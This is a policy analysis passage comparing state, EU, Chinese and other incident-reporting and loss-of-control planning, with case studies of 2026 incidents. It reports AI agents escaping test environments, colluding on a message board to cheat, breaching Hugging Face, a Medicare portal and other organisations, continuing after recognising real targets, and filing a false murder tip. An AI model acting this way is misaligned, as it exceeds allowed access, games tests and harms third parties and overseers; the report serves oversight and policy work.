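California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same wording to define a critical safety incident in four ways.

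- Someone or something gains access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them without authority, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- There is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

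A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of its developer or user.

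Only the deception clause applies before anyone has suffered harm. Legislators listed loss of control but didn't define it, and it counts only if it injures or kills someone. The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, so if an agent is out of control in a hospital network but hasn't yet hurt a patient, the developer could argue that the 24-hour deadline hasn't started.

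In the EU, according to the legal text in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition too requires that harm result, but the code's five-day deadline covers a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and the *self-exfiltration* of model weights, in which a model moves its own weights out of secure storage.

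The next table applies these rules to five events, most of them from earlier examples. It assumes that the developer has signed the EU code.

| Event | State laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escape from a test, enter three companies and copy documents | No, unless they deceived the developer's monitoring and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk | 5 days |
| A model copies its weights to an outside server, and nobody is hurt | No, with the same exception | 5 days |
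| Spies use a model to break into a handful of organisations, as in the GTG-1002 campaign | No, on the published facts | 5 days, if the breaches count as serious |
| A user spends weeks asking about a dangerous pathogen | No | No |
| A model writes the wrong dose, and a patient dies | Probably not, since nobody lost control of the model | 10 days |

The EU column is less certain than it looks, because the code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's own definitions. A company could therefore argue that a model's escape isn't a serious incident if it causes no lasting harm. But the drafters named self-exfiltration and set a deadline for reporting it, so they probably didn't intend companies to wait until someone had died. The code also covers "the entire model lifecycle", so an escape during testing isn't automatically exempt.

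Under the code, a company reports patterns in near misses only if it can reasonably connect them with a serious incident, and it may wait until after its first report to include them. The voluntary federal practices mention near misses, but the state laws don't.

In the pathogen case, none of the four laws requires the early warning that health officials would need. Any sensible developer would still call the FBI voluntarily.

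### What must the recipient do?

The agencies that receive reports have far lighter duties than the companies. California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes, must review developers' reports. It may pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 doesn't set a deadline for the review, require the office to warn victims or other developers, or give it the power to order a developer to switch off a model.

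The California Legislature wrote in its findings that reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's legislators reused the sentence but kept only "monitor effectively". New York's wording describes both laws more accurately, since neither contains instructions for a response.

New York's office must also review reports, and may forward them after weighing factors such as how severe the incident is, whether the risk continues and whether other agencies need to coordinate. The office can also write further rules, including rules on what information companies must provide after an incident, according to Wiley Rein. It could use a rule to set a deadline for passing urgent reports to the right agency, without new legislation.

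Illinois law requires two recipients to review the report but doesn't specify which takes the lead. Choosing an emergency management agency, as Illinois and California did, is sensible because such agencies already deal with hospitals, utilities and police. A new unit in a financial regulator will have to build those relationships.

The EU code sets out commitments by companies, so it contains no steps for the AI Office to take. A company must say in its first report what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do, which is useful when the company understands the model much better than the officials. The Commission has stronger powers elsewhere in the AI Act and can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But it must follow a supervisory procedure to use those powers, and an agent could keep spreading between servers in the meantime.

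The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Companies must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Act legal points out that the form lacks a clear field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last. This is a small flaw, but it could make it harder for an official with several reports about one incident to tell which is current.

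Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident, through a channel that each state must set up, and the EU code requires companies to tell users and other businesses about reporting channels. The haulage company in the three break-ins example could therefore alert the authorities itself. It would have trouble explaining why the event qualifies, because the evidence of deception is in the developer's logs. The state offices also don't have to review reports from the public.

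The state offices must later publish or pass on anonymised totals. California's first annual report is due from 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's in 2029. Developers may rarely decide that the definition applies, and these reports will show how often they did.

Large developers must send the states summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which could help before an incident. California's emergency office may therefore learn that an unreleased model has become dangerous while federal health or security officials have heard nothing. The office may pass the warning on informally, but SB 53 doesn't require it to, and the law's forwarding clause mentions only incident reports and reports from employees.

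### A promise to notify and a plan to act together

All three state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. In Illinois, this duty starts in 2028. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a published promise to call a particular agency within a day would become enforceable.

Holding companies to their own policies gives them a reason to promise little. A developer that writes "we will contact the appropriate authorities as needed" can hardly violate its own policy. New York's law is better drafted on this point because it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" each one.

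The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a more demanding standard for models that customers already use. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes the proposal in four stages.

First, the company studies how its model could cause harm and chooses *triggers*, such as an unusual pattern of use or an outside report of abuse. It writes a playbook for responding to them. Second, it monitors the model and outside sources, and sorts incidents by impact and urgency. Third, staff carry out the playbook, and in severe cases they agree with other companies and agencies such as CISA on how to contain the incident. Fourth, they repair the model, check that it works and record what they learned.

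The institute's toolkit for the third stage runs from mild to drastic:

- block particular users, or admit only people the company has checked in advance;
- limit how often anyone can use the model;
- switch off a feature or capability;
- forbid some uses, for example in critical infrastructure;
- shut the model down.

These options matter because a government that thinks it can only leave a model running or shut it down will hesitate to ask for a shutdown. If criminals were using a model to attack power companies, officials and the developer could agree to suspend its ability to run hacking tools while hospitals kept using it for transcription. Neilon acknowledges that the toolkit hardly works for models that anyone can download. It was also designed more for misuse of released models than for agents that escape from a test.

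The EU code is fairly strong on the first and last of the four stages. Companies must look for incidents in police reports, the press, research and incident databases, and after an incident they must analyse the root cause and keep the records for at least five years. The state laws require less, since an amended report is optional. All four laws are weakest on the third stage, because they require companies to notify the authorities but don't require the two to agree in advance on what happens next.

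Neilon judged in December 2024 that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. Anthropic, for instance, committed to developing "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios" but gave few details. That judgment predates all three state laws and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so it shouldn't count against the companies' current policies. It is still a reason to check whether those policies, and those of Meta and xAI, include such plans.

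A company that says it will tell "relevant authorities" about a serious event has promised only to notify them. To act jointly, the company and the government would need to settle at least five things beforehand: which agency the company calls, what triggers the call, how quickly it must come, who decides on each item in the toolkit, and when they rehearse. The state laws now specify the first three for a narrow class of incidents. They leave the decision about a shutdown to the company and require no joint exercises.

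New York and Illinois also require each large developer to file the names of a first, second and third contact. This is close to the named contact that the national cyber plan lacks. But these contacts are responsible for answering inquiries about the law from the state or other government bodies, so a compliance lawyer who works office hours would meet the requirement. A duty engineer with the authority to suspend an account at any hour would be far more useful. Either state could ask for one on its filing form.

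### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The US federal government's relationship with AI developers still depends on voluntary commitments. In late September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the principles "morally binding" (MeriTalk, 2026), meaning that nobody can enforce them in court. The Future Society objects more generally that no US agency can verify whether companies keep their safety commitments.

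An external auditor might notice that a company had failed to report an incident, but probably not until months later. The accord may improve how companies are run, but as described in the press, it doesn't set up a way for a company and the government to manage an emergency together.

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force, and CISA has no seat on it. Under its charter, the group will review how companies currently report breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relies on the *Wall Street Journal*. It will also consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to notify the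 government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards, Hindustan Times reports.

A federal duty to report attempts to get around safeguards would have a much wider trigger than the states use. It could cover an escaped AI agent before the agent hurt anyone. Taken literally, it would also cover every user who tries to trick a chatbot, so the wording would need a threshold.

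The group has 120 days to report to the president, so its report is due around 1 February 2027 if the period began on 4 October. It has several powerful members, including Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth, but Democrats in Congress doubt it will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or just public relations.

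Clayton has sounded more willing than the president to regulate. On 17 October he discussed a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. He said officials "immediately told Anthropic" to help those affected, fix the problem and prevent a repeat. He also said that Americans wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat", and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. He cited the visa case as a reason to consider compulsory reporting.

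Clayton's account shows how much the government can do by telephone when a company wants to cooperate. It also shows the limit of "existing authorities", because he described telling Anthropic what to do but didn't name a law that obliged the company to comply. The group's November discussion of reporting concerned victims of attacks, who need a different reporting rule than developers do.

### What a legal duty would gain and lose

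The state laws do little to ease companies' fear that a candid report will lead to a fine. Illinois sends every report to its Attorney General, who also sues for the fines. California's SB 53 has no clause to stop the state's Attorney General from using a report as evidence that a company broke its own framework. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats protects companies more. The European Commission takes a middle position by telling companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice.

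The states also require very little detail: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and, on the reporting form, whether the company was using the model internally. An official could learn from this that something had gone wrong, but almost nothing about how to stop it. The EU requires a company's first report to cover seven points, including the chain of events and the company's response, and to state which facts the company doesn't yet have. The EU's approach is a better basis for a federal form, because officials can see from the missing facts what to ask next.

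All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, with good reason, since a report might describe a flaw that others could exploit. Secrecy also encourages candour, but it harms people who don't see the reports. The reporting rules don't require the developer to tell the victim, or the state to tell rival companies whose agents may have the same fault. California and Illinois partly offset this by protecting employees who report dangers to the authorities. That protection matters because the company alone initially decides whether an event meets the definition of an incident.

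A developer can voluntarily call the government well before any legal deadline, but a voluntary system cannot force developers to report promptly, and in 2026 some took months. A 72-hour rule would mainly prevent those long delays. It would still be too slow to help contain a fast-moving agent.

A broader duty to report would bring back false alarms, but a narrow trigger would avoid most of them. A developer should have to report when its agent has entered someone else's system without permission, or when the developer can't confirm that it can stop the agent, even if no one has been hurt. These events are serious and hopefully uncommon, and engineers can recognise them without having to decide whether a catastrophic risk has "materialized".

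Congress could set such a duty without making companies prepare four different reports. The state laws let officials accept a federal standard in place of their own reporting rules if it is substantially equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of each report at the same time, and Illinois would accept only a federal system that also requires independent audits. The October practices probably don't qualify, since they are voluntary and leave the timing of most reports to the developer. A federal rule with a 72-hour limit and an audit requirement could satisfy all three states, which would give companies the single set of rules they have asked for in other contexts.

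## How did the arrangements work in the incidents of 2026?

No government appears to have activated a national emergency plan because of an AI agent in 2026. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did enter the systems of several companies and an Australian government portal without permission, and Google confirmed breaches involving its Gemini models in September. The known damage was small. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their own agents, and officials who heard about a case afterwards mostly had to improvise.

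The table gives dates for five cases. It separates the time a developer took to notice an incident from the time it then took to tell the victim, because critics often add the two together. All dates are in 2026, except possibly those of 19 visa applications.

| Case | Event | Discovery by the developer (days since the event) | Notice to the victim (days since discovery) | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
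|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (7 to 9) | 20 July (0) | Not established | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August (54) | 10 September (30) | Same notice; the national cyber agency heard on 15 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April onwards | 24 July (85 to 114 for the earliest) | 27 July (3), except one it couldn't reach | Not established | 30 July |
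| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September (72) | 7 October (9) | Same notice | 9 October |
| Anthropic model files 20 US visa applications | 19 in August (year disputed), one in May | Not established | 8 October | Same notice | By 10 October |

### Most of the delay came before discovery

In all four cases with a known discovery date, the developer took longer to find the incident than to report it. Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the false tip unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Almost nine-tenths of that delay passed before Anthropic discovered the incident.

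This limits what the new reporting laws can achieve, because their deadlines start only when a company knows of or suspects an incident. Under a 72-hour rule, Australia would have heard 27 days sooner and the Philadelphia police six days sooner, but the organisations that Anthropic's models breached would have heard no sooner. The American state laws probably wouldn't have covered most of these cases, since nobody was hurt.

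Developers found most of the incidents by reviewing old test records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and within a day identified three breaches among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic missed a fourth breach, from January. SecurityWeek reports that the first scan left out a batch of records, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for outside investigators.

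OpenAI is checking tests dating back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company spends more than $500,000 a day on the search and uses AI models to help review about 50 petabytes of data. The search may well uncover more old incidents.

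Most victims did not notice the intrusions. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion. An OpenAI executive agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden if the company hadn't emailed. Hugging Face, the exception, found the intruder itself and announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

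### How two companies solved the Hugging Face case

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. Its agents got out of the closed test environment and looked for material that would help them pass the test. They gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents had been helping one another cheat on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

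The discovery delay of seven to nine days makes OpenAI's response look better than it was. Around 26 May, staff had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, saved its data and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

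OpenAI therefore had an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand the significance of the message board. The federal practices published that October address almost exactly this mistake, and call for developers to restart only after a structured assessment.

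The two companies worked out themselves that their incidents were connected. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, a customer, contacted it to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about strange activity inside its network, which seemed unrelated to the attack. While investigating on 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

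The American cyber plan gives the FBI and CISA the job of matching records from separate victims. They might have done so sooner if OpenAI and Hugging Face had both sent them details by 17 July, but OpenAI had not yet connected its earlier alerts with an attack on anyone else. No agency appears to have announced a coordination group for the case. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week by the time anyone knew whose agents had carried it out.

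Independent researchers then examined the agents' behaviour, but no independent examination of the response has been published. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Fortune reports in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR (2026) notes that it took no payment and that its review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. The account of who knew what on 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI, whose staff let the test continue.

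METR has since asked that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and have access to the models and training data. It has documented 44 cases of agents that acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Anthropic's three breaches

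Anthropic's models were asked to break into fictional companies. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. The models mistook real organisations for part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems.

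Anthropic led the response with Irregular. It stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs, and told Irregular and two of the victims four days later. That is a reasonable pace for a company that had to establish what had happened. On 30 July it was still trying to reach the third victim, which CISA could have helped with under the draft national plan. Anthropic's account doesn't mention asking for such help or reporting to any government.

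It is debatable whether these breaches count as control incidents under the October definition, because the instructions did not limit where the models could look for the secret they had to find. Anthropic wrote in July that the events were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. But in all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and still carried on.

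In a later and harsher assessment, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. An official who had only the July account might have treated the matter as a configuration error and asked nothing about the models. Anthropic has agreed to an eight-week METR investigation, which either side may propose to extend. METR's terms are considerably better than those it had at OpenAI, because it can see records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees about confidential matters.

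### Australia's warning went to a public mailbox

An OpenAI agent doing research on public medicine spending got around the blocks on a Medicare statistics portal. It reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The Australian government believes the agent saw no personal information. OpenAI learned of the breach on 11 August but waited until 10 September to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI sent the email to a public address that researchers usually use to report software flaws.

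Services Australia took another five days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach nine days after that. He mostly criticized OpenAI, with good reason, but the government also had trouble getting the warning to the right people. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that his investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

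The government set up a taskforce and did not announce that it had activated a standing plan. The taskforce will decide, among other things, whether existing procedures suit cyber incidents involving AI, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation, and the minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. Albanese also sought advice on whether to refer the case to the federal police, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". A taskforce and a forensic team were probably enough for an old portal with non-sensitive data.

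Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the victims, and had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information". When committee members asked why OpenAI hadn't gone to ministers, he said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

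That explanation is believable, but an apology won't fix the underlying problem. An engineer who finds a foreign government's portal in a log has no obvious person to call, so the published security address is a natural choice. Duty contacts like those missing from the American arrangements would help here too. OpenAI's decision to wait 30 days is much harder to excuse, because it could have sent a first email stating only that an agent had entered the portal and that details would follow.

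Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had let it warn the New South Wales government the week before about another hack, within 48 hours. If the company's own account is right, most of the improvement came from faster detection. Kwon also said OpenAI would welcome compulsory reporting, which the Australian government is considering.

### Visa forms, a false tip and a new task force

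The White House's Super Intelligence Force got its first case on 8 October, when Anthropic told officials that a model under test had submitted visa applications to a live State Department website. The next day, the task force issued a statement to the whole industry, which Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes as its first "action". According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), companies must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent repeats.

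The statement called the process "not optional" but gave no penalty for ignoring it. Officials had at least responded within a day.

The sources disagree about how late Anthropic's warning was. PJ Media, an opinion site that cites a State Department official, dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates the 19 to August 2026. The delay for those 19 was either more than 13 months or between five and ten weeks. The State Department didn't process any of the forms, and no one had hacked its systems.

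The federal cyber plan fits this case poorly. Submitting a form through a public website doesn't obviously endanger a network, even if the applicant doesn't exist. The task force described the incidents as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems, treating them more like false statements than break-ins. But if an agent sent 20,000 applications, consular staff would have a backlog, and it is unclear whether CISA, the State Department or the task force would lead the response.

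Philadelphia police themselves dealt with a false murder tip from Claude Haiku 4.5. The model was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came across a form for information about an unsolved murder. It invented a witness who had seen someone matching a description near the scene. Anthropic's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but didn't cover submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

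A spam filter caught the message before any detective saw it. Without the filter, the invented witness could have been in a murder file for 81 days before anyone told the police. Anthropic met police officials the day after notifying them and also informed the White House. It ended the testing process responsible for the message, and later cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

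### Ten of 122 British test runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the case under agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that acted on the live internet during cybersecurity evaluations. Because a government body was running the tests, the case differs somewhat from the familiar one in which a developer reports to officials.

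The 19 actions came from only ten of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, so they weren't 19 independent failures. That rate doesn't apply to AI products in general, because these agents were connected to the real internet and working on security problems, which encourage them to look for ways past obstacles. An assistant asked to book a train has far less reason to break into anything. The finding is better evidence that an expert tester can miss a route out of its own test, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

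### If the agents had kept going

These incidents tested how companies notice and report trouble, but hardly tested how a government would take control of a severe emergency. The attack on Hugging Face would probably rate only level 1 or 2 on the American severity scale, because the known damage was confined to a few companies' systems. Neither CISA nor the FBI appears to have announced a coordination group, even for the more harmful ARTEX attacks that autumn.

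The number of victims is a better reason for concern. Information Age reports that by early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Only OpenAI had the full list, because each government could see just the cases in its own country. No international body appears to have collected the notices, so an official in Canberra who wanted to know whether the Medicare incident was part of a wider pattern had to rely on the company. If the incidents had all happened in one week and done serious damage, OpenAI's staff would have had to brief dozens of authorities while trying to stop the agents.

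OpenAI also took longer to shut down its models than a government might expect. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July and had reportedly stopped all work with the model family by 23 July. It halted training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, then found another version from the same family running on 29 July. OpenAI therefore needed nine days to find every running version, even on machines it controlled, though the delay seems to have done no further harm to Hugging Face.

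## Do any governments plan for a loss of control?

No country appears to have published a national plan for a loss of control of AI. Several governments have named the risk, and some require developers to report certain forms of it or advise them on how to avoid it. In July 2026 OpenAI could still switch off its agents, though it took nine days to find every running version. If a country's leading developer couldn't switch off its agents, the government would have little written guidance to follow.

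Some governments may have secret plans. Governments classify many of their plans for war and for keeping the state running after a disaster. They would have good reason to classify plans for a loss of control too, since an AI system with internet access could read a public version. The lack of a public plan is therefore only limited evidence about what defence ministries have prepared. It is stronger evidence about how prepared cloud companies, power utilities and hospitals are, because they would carry out much of the response and can't follow a plan they haven't seen.

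### Six governments compared

The table separates four kinds of preparation that are easy to confuse.

| Government | Names the risk | Requires reports of it | Advises companies | Public national plan to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | In California, and from January 2027 in New York and Illinois, once it has killed or injured someone | Federal practices of October 2026 | Apparently none |
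| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Guidance of 2023 on safety processes for frontier developers | Apparently none |
| European Union | Yes | Yes, though a company could dispute whether a harmless escape counts | Code of practice for the most capable models | Apparently none |
| China | Yes | Providers should report AI incidents, but loss of control isn't a category | Non-binding safety framework | A general plan that mentions AI once |
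| Australia | Yes | No, but the government is considering compulsory reporting | General guidance on AI | Apparently none |
| Canada | Yes | No | Voluntary code of 2023 for generative AI | Apparently none |

All six governments signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned of "unintended issues of control" with advanced AI but did not commit any of them to prepare a response.

The US federal practices of October 2026 assume that a developer can still reach its agent. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had already identified gaps in federal planning. It asked the government to name one agency to lead on AI risks, write contingency plans for particular scenarios and rehearse them with companies. It described the AI Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that left open who would have the authority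 to do what. The White House has since asked its Super Intelligence Force to recommend improvements.

Britain studies the risk more closely than most countries through its AI Security Institute, which tests models for the abilities they would need to escape control. Its emergency planning is much less specific. The 2023 National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, treated AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a lasting pressure on society, and gave it no emergency scenario of its own. Later editions left chronic risks to a separate document. Under the Amber Book, the central guidance on managing crises of any kind, one department leads the response to each emergency, and the Cabinet Office can choose the department if it isn't obvious which should lead. This would probably put a department in charge within a few hours, but neither the Register nor the Amber Book appears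 to explain what ministers should do about an AI system that nobody can stop.

The EU asks the most of companies. Its code of practice lists loss of control among four risks that need special attention. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare the code with Chinese and American rules in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. They note that the code requires developers to define levels of dangerous capability, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models might pass the highest level. Officials could use these estimates to prepare, but no published EU plan shows them doing so. In an emergency, they would have to rely on the general arrangements for cyber and political crises.

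Australia's taskforce on the Medicare breach is still deciding whether existing procedures suit cyber incidents that involve AI. Canada has a federal emergency plan for all hazards and an AI safety institute that does research. Neither country appears to have published anything more specific.

The lack of a shared threshold makes planning harder everywhere. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a July 2025 RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs were. It also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The American definition of a control incident fills part of this gap, but it describes a smaller event, in which the operator may still be able to shut the agent down. Officials still have no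 agreed test for when a control incident has become a loss of control.

### China's national plan

China comes closest to having a national plan that includes AI, though people sometimes overstate how close. In February 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, released a new National Emergency Response Plan to replace arrangements from 2005. It covers four classes of sudden events that cause or could cause serious harm to society: natural disasters, accidents (including cybersecurity incidents), public health emergencies and threats to social order.

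AI isn't in any of the four classes. The words "artificial intelligence security" appear once, in a long list of things that officials should monitor for early signs of trouble. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. On its own, the mention is weak support for that, because the list also includes plant pests, food safety and unusual movements in financial markets. An April 2025 speech by President Xi Jinping is better evidence that the leadership wants more than monitoring. He told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that China should set up "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

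An official could still use the plan in a loss of control, for example if a Chinese company couldn't stop an AI agent that was spreading between data centres in three provinces.

- *Reporting.* The company must try to contain the event at once and report truthfully to the local authorities. If the event could grow into one of the two most serious grades, officials must report it upwards immediately, whatever its current grade.
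- *Coordination.* The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, coordinates cybersecurity incidents, so it would probably take this one. The plan doesn't assign AI to any ministry by name.
- *Command.* The three provinces would respond jointly or under the central government, which can create a national command for the most serious events, with members from the ministries and the military.
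- *Powers.* Once they have issued a warning, authorities can suspend business, production and transport where necessary. They can also requisition private property as emergency supplies, which they might try to stretch to computing equipment.

Two of these provisions are better suited to AI than their American equivalents. The first is the duty to report what an event could become, which means reporting doesn't have to wait for damage. The second is the instruction to raise the response level decisively for extreme events that are improbable but very dangerous. A loss of control fits that description well, and nobody would have to prove first that it belongs in a particular category.

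But the plan leaves the conditions for each response level to more specific plans, which ministries write for particular hazards. For example, the emergency plan for data-security incidents in industry defines an incident as one in which data is altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used. It sets four grades of incident and puts a leading group in the industry ministry in charge. Zhang and colleagues' survey of Chinese AI rules includes no plan of this kind for AI. Without one, officials would have to decide during the event what counts as an AI incident and how to grade it.

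### China's guide for AI services

In September 2025 China also issued a guide for companies that run generative AI services, such as chatbots. It comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, and is also meant for the government departments that handle incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025).

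MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports ten categories of incident. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, describes three broad types: harmful or illegal content, data leaks and tampering, and cyberattacks. Under the guidelines, companies assign each incident one of four levels, with 1 the most severe, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Level 1 includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security, and level 2 includes a mass leak of sensitive personal data.

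The steps resemble those in other incident guides. A company should appoint a response team, hold drills, and keep libraries of test cases and forbidden keywords. It should monitor the model's inputs and outputs in real time, with automatic alerts. When something goes wrong, it should classify the incident, activate its plan, contain the damage, restore and test the service, and review what happened. It must tell regulators immediately about incidents at levels 1 to 3, while level 4 needs only a routine report.

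The guide doesn't mention loss of control, as Concordia AI points out. If a company's agent escaped and attacked somebody, the company could perhaps report it as a cyberattack, since the guide covers AI-generated cyberattacks. The guide's containment measures would help much less. They include suspending the service and retraining the model, and the company couldn't do either to a copy it can't reach.

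TC260 does cover loss of control in a separate document, its AI Safety Governance Framework. The 2025 version, which is non-binding and mainly about reducing risk beforehand, adds "prevent loss of control" as a principle. According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a third version followed in September 2026, the same month China's AI regulator flagged the risk. The emergency guide doesn't appear to have changed to match.

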